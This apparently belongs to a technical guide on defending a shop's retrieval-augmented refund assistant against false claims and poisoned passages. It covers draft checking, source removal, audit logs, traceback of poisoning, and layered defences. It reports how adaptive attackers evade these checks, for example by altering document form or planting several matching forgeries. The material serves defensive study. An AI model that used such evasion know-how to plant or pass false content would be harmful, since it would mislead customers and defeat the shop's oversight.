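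## Checking the answer before it is sent

A false refund period can get past all the earlier defences, and the model can also make its own mistakes while writing, even with the right page in its context. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests models on summarising a supplied document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. The shop can therefore add a check on the assistant's draft before the customer sees it.

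### From a draft to a decision

Suppose the customer who bought her shoes on 2 May writes on 1 July, and the assistant drafts this reply: "You bought the shoes on 2 May. Our refund period is 90 days, so your order still qualifies. Our clerk also promised you a refund by phone. The soles normally last two years."

Software splits the draft into single claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "your order" with the order number. A judge and a rule then handle each claim the same way they handle claims in a customer's message.

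| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| She bought the shoes on 2 May | The order record gives the same date | Keep |
| The refund period is 90 days | The policy page gives 30 days | Correct |
| Her order still qualifies | The order is 60 days old | Correct |
| A clerk promised a refund | No record of the call | Pass to a person |
| The soles last two years | None | Withhold |

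The third claim contains no figure, so a program that only replaced "90" with "30" would leave it unchanged. The system should therefore check the corrected reply again. It should also hold any refund request that came with the draft, because correcting a sentence doesn't recover money the shop has already paid.

Longer replies produce more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 34% of replies made up of four true claims. When the flagged claim is minor, like the one about the soles, removing it makes more sense than holding up the whole reply.

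A claim-by-claim check also misses facts the draft leaves out. "Our standard refund period is 30 days" is true, but it misleads a customer whose December purchase has a 90-day refund period. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compared two ways of scoring models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One measured only the share of a model's claims that the data supported, and the other also counted the facts the model left out. The two methods ranked the models differently in all three languages tested. To catch omissions, the shop could list what every refund answer must include, such as the period for that order and the date it starts.

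### Three kinds of check

The judge can compare the draft with a trusted store, with the model's answers when software repeats the question, or with its answers when software removes one source. Each kind should catch different errors:

| Origin of the wrong figure | Trusted store | Repeated answers | Removing one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents "60 days" | Caught | Often caught, because the figure varies | Usually missed, because no source is responsible |
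| The customer insists on 90 days | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the software also tries removing the customer's claim |
| One forged passage gives 90 days | Caught | Missed | Usually caught |
| Two forged passages give 90 days | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The shop's own page is out of date | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Checking against a trusted store

A check against documents fails if it uses the same passages that misled the model. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, demonstrated this with small Qwen2.5 models on a Raspberry Pi. They chose 30 questions that the 3B model had answered correctly and added five poisoned passages for each. The model then answered none correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

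The researchers applied three checks to the planted answers. The first required a close match between the question and a retrieved passage, the second looked for the answer's words in a passage, and the third used a small model to estimate whether a passage entailed the answer. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers passed all three. The small model gave the 14 answers an average entailment probability of 0.92, which was reasonable because the poisoned passages did support them. Similarly, a saved chat that gives the refund period as 90 days supports a draft with the same figure. The checker should therefore get the policy page from the trusted store and ignore anything customers have written, including the current message.

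A genuine passage can also mislead a checker, because it can contain the words of an answer without answering the question. In another test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis asked questions that, according to the benchmark, the documents did not answer, although they covered the same topics. The 7B model gave 23 answers, and 22 of them matched words in a retrieved passage.

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested a way to check a model's answers against independent knowledge. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they first added medical misinformation to the model's training data at a rate of 0.001%. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change. They then screened the model's output against biomedical knowledge graphs.

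The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its flags were correct. For every 100 harmful outputs, it would catch about 92 and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones. As with flags on customers' claims, a larger share of its flags would be wrong if harmful output were rarer. The result is still encouraging because the falsehoods came from training, so repeating the question could have produced them again, and there was no retrieved passage to remove.

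### How accurate claim checkers are

The main public test of claim checkers, LLM-AggreFact, pairs each claim with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it. It scores checkers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

The final score is the average across 11 sets of claims, and guessing would give about 50%. As of November 2026, the best systems scored about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, their company's product, and 79.45% for the best system already on the leaderboard, a difference too small to be meaningful. GauntletScore's results ranged from 60.0% on one set to 90.6% on another.

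GauntletScore asks up to three models from different providers about each part of a claim, and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. On a sample of the test, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. One of its rules compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source, which is the check a refund desk needs most. But that rule and one other together decided only 189 of the 29,320 test claims, so the overall score is little evidence of how well the system would catch a wrong refund period.

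Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The rejection rates for supported claims below were calculated from the paper's counts.

| Measure | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort |
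|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | About 18% | About 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |

If 1,000 drafts each made one claim and 20 of those claims were unsupported, at these rates Astra would catch about 17 of the 20 and block about 260 correct drafts. Jev would catch about 15 and block about 180. Statements about refund periods are simpler than most claims in the benchmark, so the shop should see fewer false alarms, but it would have to measure the rate on its own drafts. More reasoning effort barely helped Astra, which still accepted 13.1% of the unsupported claims.

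The benchmark contains errors, so these scores are approximate. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous examples in fact-checking benchmarks, including parts of LLM-AggreFact. A checker can be marked wrong for a verdict that is defensible or even right.

Finding the evidence can be harder than judging it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions. It judged 87.3% correctly with the right evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. On 55 climate claims, the corresponding figures were 70.9%, 69.1% and 60.0%. Poor evidence was worse than none in both tests, so the shop should link each type of order to the page that governs it instead of searching again for each check.

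Models may also be too ready to find fault. *VeriTaS* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on recent claims, some of them with images or video. Many of the models had a strong bias towards rating claims as compromised. That bias may be weaker for short statements of policy, but a shop would miss it by testing its checker only on false drafts.

### Why repeated answers don't show truth

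A self-consistency check runs the same question through a model several times and compares the answers. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a guessed figure tends to vary. Without a policy page to consult, the model might give the refund period as 60 days, then 30, then 45. Such disagreement is a warning that the model has no firm basis for its answer.

A false claim in the context removes that variation, because every attempt starts from the same claim. Suppose the customer's insistence raises the probability of "90 days" to 0.95, and the software asks five times. All five answers will be "90 days" in 77% of cases (0.95⁵), and at least three will be "90 days" in 99.9% of cases. Asking more times makes a false majority more likely. Agreement shows how probable the context and training make an answer, but not whether it is true.

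Asking the model to review its own draft in the same context has the same weakness. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe self-checks as inheriting the model's unreliability. A vote across several models also cannot remove a falsehood that they have all accepted.

If a customer instead pastes in the genuine December announcement, the model may alternate between the announcement's 90 days and the 30 days on an outdated page. The software would then flag this customer's correct answer as inconsistent but pass the other customer's false answer because it is consistent.

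Repeating the question is more informative if the context changes between attempts. The software can send the question once with the customer's full message and once without the claim about the refund period. If the answer changes from 90 days to 30, the first answer depended on the customer's claim.

### Removing one source at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, apply this idea to retrieved passages. Their system first answers with all five passages in the context, then answers five more times with a different passage left out each time. It measures the effect of removing each passage in two ways:

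- **Stability**, *s*, is the similarity between the embeddings of the original answer and the answer without the passage. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction.
- **Entropy change**, Δ*H*, is the model's uncertainty with all the passages minus its uncertainty without this one. It is positive if removing the passage makes the model more certain.

The system combines the two into a score for each passage:

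A = (1 − s) + λ × max(0, ΔH)

In the main experiments, λ was 0.5, and the system discarded the passage with the highest score. Suppose removing a forged passage gives a similarity of 0.6 and lowers the model's uncertainty by 0.4. The passage scores (1 − 0.6) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If removing a staff article gives a similarity of 0.98 and doesn't reduce the uncertainty, the article scores 0.02, so the system discards the forged passage.

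The stability signal may work poorly for the refund desk, because the embeddings of "refunds run for 90 days" and "refunds run for 30 days" can be very similar. Kumar and colleagues warn that the system can miss answers that differ only slightly, such as by one year in a date. The shop could compare the figures directly instead, though the researchers did not test this.

RAGuard also has a second layer, a search model trained to rank poisoned passages lower. The researchers compared the layers on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers and 10% of the data poisoned:

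| Defence | Right passage among the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| Trained search only | 31.9% | 7.2% |
| Source removal only | 25.9% | 0% |
| Both | 31.4% | 0% |

These rates are based on only 69 questions that had a poisoned passage in the search results, so 10.1% is seven successful attacks and 7.2% is five. No successes in 69 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned passage ranked above the right one and misled the model. At 30% poisoning, 190 questions had a poisoned passage in the results, and source removal cut the successful attacks from 10 to none with ordinary search and from 13 to none with trained search.

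The results also omit the share of questions the system answered correctly, so they can't show how many good answers source removal made wrong. Even without a defence, the right passage was missing from the top five for most questions, and discarding a forgery could not have supplied it in those cases.

Kumar and colleagues planned an ablation, a test that runs a system with parts switched off, to measure the effects of stability and entropy separately. They had not finished it, so it is unclear whether the entropy signal adds anything. In a related analysis, a simple classifier learned to recognise poisoned passages from several signals, and entropy contributed less than answer stability, search rank or similarity to the question.

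The method's main weakness is that it can miss forged passages when several give the same false answer. If two passages give 90 days and the software removes one, the other keeps the answer at 90, so both get low scores. The researchers proposed discarding the most suspicious passage and repeating the test on the rest, but they had not measured how well this works. They also had not tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG, which adds five passages per question.

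Accurate passages can also score highly. If only one passage mentions the December extension, removing it changes the answer, so the system may discard the passage the customer needs. A safer approach would use the test only to find which source an answer depends on, then check where that source came from or compare it with the policy page.

The same approach would work for the customer's message, with the shop removing each claim in turn. RAGuard leaves the message in every call because it assumes that users ask honest questions. An answer about exchanging tight shoes should depend on what the customer says about their fit, but an answer about the refund period should not.

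### The price in delay and withheld answers

Source removal takes one extra call for each passage, so RAGuard needs six calls for five passages and eleven for ten. A shop that runs its own model can process the extra calls together and avoid much of the delay, but one that uses a provider charging per call will pay for all of them. Looking up the refund period in a trusted data store and comparing two numbers takes almost no time.

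Checks also block correct answers. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured this for the 7B model by adding checks one at a time. They used 100 questions that the documents could answer and 200 that, according to the benchmark, they could not:

| Checks in place | Answerable questions answered correctly | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 75% | 36% |
| Plus a format check | 75% | 29% |
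| Plus a minimum search similarity | 68% | 24% |
| Plus the entailment check | 61% | 24% |

The format check had almost no drawbacks. It only turned responses that contained a citation but no answer into clear refusals. The entailment check did not reduce the share of wrong answers, and it blocked seven correct ones and took about two seconds per response. The researchers partly blame their crude method of turning answers into statements and the small model that judged them, so a better version might be worth using.

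Using an expensive checker only for some claims saves money. In a test by do Rosario and Atef, Jev settled the claims it was confident about and the rest went to Astra. The cost fell to $2.92 per 1,000 claims and balanced accuracy was about the same as with Astra alone, but the combination accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending a random selection to Astra worked just as well, so Jev's confidence did not help identify the claims that needed a second check.

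The shop can instead choose its checks according to what is at stake. It could check every statement about money or policy against the trusted store and every payment against its own records, and check advice about laces more lightly. When a check blocks part of a reply, the assistant can still send the parts that passed and tell the customer that a clerk will answer the rest. A false alarm would then delay a customer's refund without denying it.

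## Audit logs, tracing and repair

Some false answers will reach customers despite every check. Suppose a customer insisted on 3 March that the refund period was 90 days, and the shop's software saved the chat as a help article the next day. On 12 March the assistant promised a second customer a refund, and on 20 March she complained that a clerk had refused it. To find out why the assistant promised the refund, staff need a record of what its context contained on 12 March, because the saved help articles may have changed since then.

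### What to record

A useful log entry for the second customer's answer would look something like this:

| Item | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | Account 5120, 12 March, 10:14 | Find who received the answer |
| Customer's claims | None about the refund period | Rule out her own message as the cause |
| Scores | Customer's reputation 0.86, article's credibility 0.7 | Find out why the system trusted each one |
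| Passages, with versions | Help article 88, version 1, and refund page, version 6 | Find the text that gave 90 days |
| Model | Name, version and settings | Run the same model again |
| Checks | Comparison with the refund page timed out | Find the check that failed |
| Decision | Reply sent, no refund paid | Work out the damage |

The versions matter because a clerk may have corrected article 88 since the old answer was given, and the current text would then not explain that answer. The log should also separate the passages that the search found from those that reached the model, because software sometimes shortens the list to fit the prompt. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs both lists, along with the complete prompt, each passage's position in it, and the answer. This takes no extra model calls.

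According to *Beyond Training* (2026), four vendors, including Anthropic and Google, offer tools that log retrieved documents, the content passed to the model and the citations in its answer. But the model writes those citations, and nobody independently verifies them. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that when models were asked to identify the sentences that contributed to an answer, roughly half of the provenance they gave could not be verified. The shop should therefore have its software record the passages given to the assistant, and treat the assistant's own account of its sources as something to check.

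### A log that reveals later changes

An ordinary log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable by linking the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different entry with the same hash.

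A toy function shows how the chain works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of days in the entry and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 11. Suppose someone later changes the second entry from 90 days to 30, to hide where the false figure came from:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager publishes the refund page: 30 days | 7 × 11 + 30 = 107, so 07 | 07 |
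| 2. Software saves help article 88: 90 days | 7 × 7 + 90 = 139, so 39 | 7 × 7 + 30 = 79, so 79 |
| 3. Assistant answers account 5120: 90 days | 7 × 39 + 90 = 363, so 63 | 7 × 79 + 90 = 643, so 43 |

The third entry's text is the same as before, but its hash no longer matches.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash after the change, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. To detect this, the shop can send the newest hash to an outside auditor every night. If the auditor holds 63 and the shop's log now gives 43, someone has altered an entry. Changes made before the nightly message would still go unnoticed.

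The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If a customer's false claim enters the log as shop policy, the chain will preserve the mistake. Digital signatures have the same limit. *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes signed packages that contain a report, its evidence and a list of file hashes, and acknowledges that a signature "does not make every statement true".

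### Tracing a wrong answer to the store

If one retrieved passage contains the 90-day figure, a clerk can find it by reading the log entry. Larger stores need software to find such passages, particularly when an attacker has planted more of them than one search returns. Two systems from largely the same research team do this, and Xu and colleagues count both among the few defences that focus on the integrity and repair of the store.

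Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced the first, RAGForensics. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported:

1. The system retrieves the five passages most similar to the question.
2. A language model reads each passage and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is correct.
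3. The system sets aside the passages that the model flags and searches again, so that any lower-ranked forgeries move up.
4. It stops once it has found five passages that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested RAGForensics with GPT-4o-mini on three question sets, with five poisoned passages per question. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the unpoisoned ones. Accuracy stayed at 96.4% or higher when attackers who knew the method added the correct answer to their forgeries, or a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer.

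*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents the second system, RAGOrigin. The system first decides how many stored passages to examine. It ranks passages by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of five, and has the model answer from one group at a time. It stops when half of the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. If an attacker's ten planted passages fill the first two groups, and the next two groups give other answers, the system will examine 20 passages.

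It then scores each passage on three measures:

- **Similarity** compares the embeddings of the passage and the question.
- **Relevance** measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the passage.
- **Influence** measures how probable the passage makes the reported wrong answer.

The system puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them into one score per passage. It then clusters the passages into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned. This avoids a fixed threshold, which would have to suit every kind of attack.

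In the main tests, across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest passages. With the flagged passages removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. Tracing took about two seconds per wrong answer on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. RAGOrigin also remained accurate when ten relevant passages per question were added between the wrong answer and the investigation, so it can cope with some changes to the store.

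In the same tests, RAGForensics did poorly against four attacks that planted text to make the assistant refuse to answer. These attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the researchers removed the text RAGForensics had flagged. The researchers think instructions in the planted text misled the model doing the judging. For the five attacks that planted a chosen answer, the success rate after removal was at most 5%. The shop would therefore gain little from the more complicated system if its only concern were a false refund period.

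### Responsible passages and false passages

Both systems find the passages that produced an answer, whether or not those passages are false, so they are useful for honest mistakes too. If the refund page is out of date and a customer reports that its figure is wrong, tracing should lead staff to the page.

But it also gives the customer who wants 90 days another way to attack, by reporting the assistant's correct answer of 30 days as an error. RAGForensics would then trace "30 days" to the refund page and flag the page as poisoned. If the software automatically deleted flagged passages, it would remove the correct policy from the document store. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is open to such false reports and recommend having a person verify the result. At the shop, this should be someone with permission to edit the page.

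A wrong answer may also have a cause outside the store. RAGOrigin suggests asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from what the model learned in training. This check correctly identified 97% of errors that had occurred without an attack. RAGForensics instead removes the flagged passages and repeats the question. If the wrong answer persists, it classifies the error as not caused by an attack on the store.

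Neither system was built to trace a claim in the customer's own messages. RAGOrigin handles only single questions, while a customer may have argued for the 90-day claim over several turns. The shop can trace such a claim by rerunning the logged conversation without it, as it might when checking a draft.

### Finding the exact words

Deleting a whole passage can remove useful information. Article 88 might contain a page of correct advice about packing shoes and only one sentence about the 90-day period. Cui and Liu's proposed system, RAGCharacter, uses the logged prompt to find the exact words responsible.

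The system first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, then runs the model again. If the error remains, the system hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, and picks the one whose absence weakens the error most. It repeats this with up to five sentences in that passage and up to 12 shorter phrases, then keeps halving the best candidate to find the smallest piece of text that affects the error. If the model still gives a wrong answer with that text hidden, the search starts again, for up to three rounds.

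These repeated rounds help when two forged passages support each other. But if five passages each give a 90-day refund period, three rounds could leave some of them in place. Cui and Liu tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, and report the best overall balance between finding planted text and avoiding false alarms on legitimate text. Staff should still read the whole sentence before editing it, because deleting only "90" from an article would leave it without a refund period.

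### Answers with cryptographic provenance

Hashes can also let people outside the shop check which sources an answer used. The blockchain-based *TrustRAG* (2026), unrelated to the TrustRAG defence that Quan and colleagues tested, hashes the retrieved documents and compares the hashes with published records. If they don't match, it does not answer. Otherwise, it sends the answer with a certificate that any recipient can check. In principle, a customer could then prove that the assistant had used version 6 of the refund page.

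Such certificates are not yet standard. *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined provides cryptographic provenance for the document store. A shop that controls its own pages could get much of the benefit by saving every version and logging each version's hash.

A valid certificate also doesn't show which document determined the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that an uncited passage can shape the answer even when every document is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved. For example, the assistant could cite the refund page but take its "90 days" from article 88. Detecting this requires changing the sources and running the model again, as RAGCharacter does.

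### Repairing the refund answer

Once staff have the log, they can work backwards from the second customer's complaint:

1. **Find the entry.** The log shows that article 88 was in the context. Its provenance leads to the chat of 3 March and the account that made the claim.
2. **Withdraw it.** Staff hide the article from the search and keep a copy as evidence. They also withdraw anything made from it, such as summaries, customer notes and saved replies, then ask the refund question again to make sure that the answer is now 30 days.
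3. **List the answers that used it.** Suppose 400 answers had article 88 in their context. Most were about packing, but 60 told customers that they had 90 days. Staff should also look for replies that say an order "still qualifies" without giving a figure.
4. **Notify the customers.** Those who are still within 30 days come first, because they can return their shoes in time if they hear soon. Others may have missed the deadline because they relied on the assistant, and the shop may have to honour what it told them, as Air Canada's lost lawsuit suggests.
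5. **Adjust reputations.** The first customer gets one refuted claim, since he may simply have been mistaken. Customers who repeated the assistant's figure in good faith should have any resulting marks removed. For someone with no other checked claims, this restores the score from 0.33 to 0.5.

The fourth step can be expensive, but skipping it would leave 60 people with a false answer even after the shop had corrected its records. Staff also need to fix the process that turned the chat into an article, or the next false claim will get past the screening before storage in the same way.

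A quicker option is rollback, which restores the whole data store to a copy from before the error. Here, the shop would restore the copy from 3 March and lose 17 days of correct edits along with article 88. Rollback makes more sense when a thief has used a clerk's account to change hundreds of pages. Staff can restore the old copy and then reapply the changes made from other accounts. Neither method recovers refunds already paid, which staff have to handle separately.

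### Claims absorbed in training

If the 90-day claim has entered a model through training feedback, it can't be removed by withdrawing an article. Training adjusts many parameters at once, and the same parameters also help the model answer other questions. The claim is also harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues note that methods for finding poisoned training examples usually need access to the model's parameters or gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust them. A shop that rents a closed model doesn't have that access.

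The most dependable repair is to restore a version of the model from before the bad ratings and retrain it without them. This requires a saved copy and a record of which ratings went into each training run. Until the new training finishes, the model also loses whatever it learned from the discarded run. Developers can instead train the current model on corrections, or use unlearning methods that try to remove the influence of particular examples. These may cost less, but a model that answers "30 days" to the test questions may still answer "90 days" when a customer words the question differently.

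In the meantime, the shop can keep the refund page in the context and check every draft against it. The false claim would remain in the model, but it would be less likely to reach a customer.

### Legal duties and data protection

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Other articles require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

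Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. An assistant that only handles shoe refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop's main reason to keep a log is that it will need one to repair mistakes.

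Keeping full logs can conflict with EU data protection law, which requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. A full log contains names, purchases and whatever else customers mention, including health details such as a latex allergy. Deleting an old conversation from a hash chain would also make the chain fail its integrity check.

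The shop can avoid the technical problem by storing conversations separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. The software should add a long random value to each conversation before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess about a short message by hashing the guess. When a conversation is due for deletion, the shop erases the text and the random value. The chain still verifies, although lawyers may have to decide whether the remaining hash counts as personal data.

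Deleting conversations still limits what staff can investigate later. If the shop erases them after six months and discovers a false article after eight, it may not be able to find out what the first customers heard. To reduce this loss, it can keep some records longer than others. Old versions of the refund page contain no personal data, so the shop can keep them for years. After erasing the conversations, it can keep the article and answer numbers, along with a way to contact each customer, for as long as someone might reasonably need a correction.

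## How the combined layers perform against attackers who adapt

A developer who combines several of these defences hopes that each will catch attacks the others miss. If three layers each miss 30% of attacks and their failures are independent, 2.7% of attacks (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 30% get through, and the second and third layers add no protection.

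Most systems will fall between these extremes. If the first layer misses 30% of attacks, the second misses 60% of those, and the third misses 90% of the attacks that passed both, 16.2% get through. The important figure for each layer is therefore its miss rate on attacks that the other layers missed, which testing the layer alone can't measure.

Mistakes against honest customers also accumulate. If each layer wrongly blocks 5% of them and the errors are independent, together the layers block 14.3%.

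Adaptive attackers make independence harder to achieve, because they look for an attack that every layer misses.

### TriShieldRAG

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested three layers that work one after another:

1. An entry screen scores each document from 0 to 1 for repetitive wording and suspicious features of form, and blocks it at 0.5 or above.
2. A trust ranking scores the passages that a search returns and drops those below 0.35.
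3. Three models (Claude, Mistral Small and the small Llama 3.2-3B) read the remaining passages and vote. If no two agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, searches again and holds one more vote.

The researchers used 100 questions from Natural Questions and a store of 2.7 million passages. For each question, they used the five poisoned passages published with PoisonedRAG. The attack success rate fell from 79% without a defence to 1% with all three layers. On HotpotQA, it fell from 89% to 10%.

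The entry screen blocked all the poisoned documents in the first test set because one feature of their form gave each a score of exactly 0.5. An adaptive attacker then changed the documents' form, which lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.31, and the screen blocked none of the 500 documents.

The other two layers didn't make up for this. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the full system and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, the rates were 85% and 86%. The alteration did weaken the attack on Natural Questions, where the unaltered version had succeeded 79% of the time with no defence, but the attacker still succeeded on most questions.

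### Why the second and third layers failed together

The trust ranking and the vote both depend on the retrieved passages as a group, so an attacker who controls much of that group can mislead both. The ranking uses this formula:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1 for an approved source, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0.1 for one labelled as poisoned. Consistency measures how many words a passage shares with the other passages, and relevance is the passage's search score.

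Suppose a search returns the shop's 30-day policy page and four forged articles that give 90 days. The forgeries resemble each other, so they might score 0.9 for consistency and 0.9 for relevance, while the page scores 0.5 and 0.7. If all five sources count as unknown, each forgery gets 0.72 and the page gets 0.54. If the page is on the approved list, its score rises to 0.765 and it ranks first. But the forgeries are still far above the 0.35 cut-off, so the models receive four passages giving 90 days and one giving 30.

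Even a label marking the forgeries as poisoned would lower their score only to 0.54. The full system failed even though the experiment labelled the attacker's documents this way, which Mohanty and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

The researchers had expected the consistency measure to start favouring poisoned passages once these made up half of the search results. It did so at 21.4% on Natural Questions, 25.1% on HotpotQA and 55.8% on MS MARCO. Passages written to support one false claim often share more vocabulary than passages by independent authors. MS MARCO's genuine passages also resemble each other, because they are web snippets full of standard phrases. The researchers' formula for predicting the threshold failed on MS MARCO, so a shop would have to measure the threshold on its own documents.

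In another test on Natural Questions, they put a fixed number of poisoned passages among the five that reached the second and third layers:

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the models | Questions, out of 100, where the system discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
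| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The models agreed most when every passage was poisoned and almost every answer was wrong. They came from three companies but read the same text. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from having models read passages separately, as RobustRAG does, rather than from using different vendors.

The paper attributes the harm on Natural Questions to the second vote, which discards the genuine passage now that it is ranked least trustworthy. The last column of the table doesn't fit this explanation well, because the system discarded genuine passages most often when there was no attack. Another possible cause is that the undefended system used one model, while the defended one let two smaller models outvote Claude. They did so on several questions where Claude was right or had noticed the conflict.

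### TRIS and a layer with its own evidence

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, added a layer that doesn't rely only on the retrieved passages. The system retrieves 50 passages per question, which leaves five poisoned ones in a small minority, and applies up to three filters:

1. A clustering filter converts the passages into embeddings with a second model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
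2. A structural filter looks for features of form that are typical of poisoned passages.
3. A consistency check asks a model to answer the question without any passages, then has it judge whether each passage contradicts that answer. It removes only strong contradictions that don't look like legitimate updates, and keeps a passage if the model is unsure.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, wrote the answers. Against the ordinary attack, the first two filters cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. The structural filter alone cut it to 4%.

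An adaptive attacker who altered the documents' form got past the structural filter almost every time. This attack succeeded on 45% of questions without a defence, 32% with the first two filters and 15% with the consistency check added. Adding the check raised the share of correct answers during the attack from 43% to 61%. The paper calls this share "clean accuracy", but the researchers measured it under attack, so it doesn't show how many good answers the filters spoil when nobody is attacking.

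The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, while the whole process took about a third of a second without it. The system can save time by running the check only when the first two filters disagree, but an attack that both filters miss might then avoid the check.

A more serious problem for the refund desk is that the consistency check relies on what the model learned in training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested it on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it gave no verdict on any of the passages. It would probably give none on a small shop's refund period either. The shop could replace the model's own answer with the policy page, but that would be a different defence and would need its own test.

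TRIS also depends on retrieving many passages. When the researchers reduced the number from 50 to five, even the ordinary attack succeeded on 85–93% of questions. They think clustering is unreliable with so few passages. The poisoned passages may also have formed the majority, which the filter is designed to keep.

### More layers, better or worse

In the TRIS results, the ordinary attack on Natural Questions succeeded 67% of the time without either layer, 33% with clustering alone, and 4% with the structural filter alone. If the two layers failed independently, using both should reduce the success rate to about 2%, and the measured rate was 3%.

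Clustering and the consistency check worked much better together than their separate effects would predict against an attacker who used the search model's internal workings to make poisoned passages rank higher. Without defenses, the attack succeeded about 74% of the time. Clustering alone reduced this to 57%, and the consistency check alone reduced it to about 71%. Using both reduced it to 27.8%, compared with the roughly 55% expected if their effects were independent. The consistency check may work better once clustering has removed some of the poisoned passages, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

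Adding a layer can also make a system worse. The ordinary attack succeeded on 3% of Natural Questions with the first two filters on, and on 9% with all three. On HotpotQA, its success rate rose from 12% to 31%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the consistency check removing genuine passages whose wording differed from what the model predicted.

Against adaptive attacks on 30 questions, TRIS did no better than the TrustRAG defence with TrustRAG's own consistency check switched on, and the researchers withdrew any claim that TRIS had an advantage. They did not test attackers who knew which embedding model the clustering filter used.

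### Where the zeros came from in a building-regulations assistant

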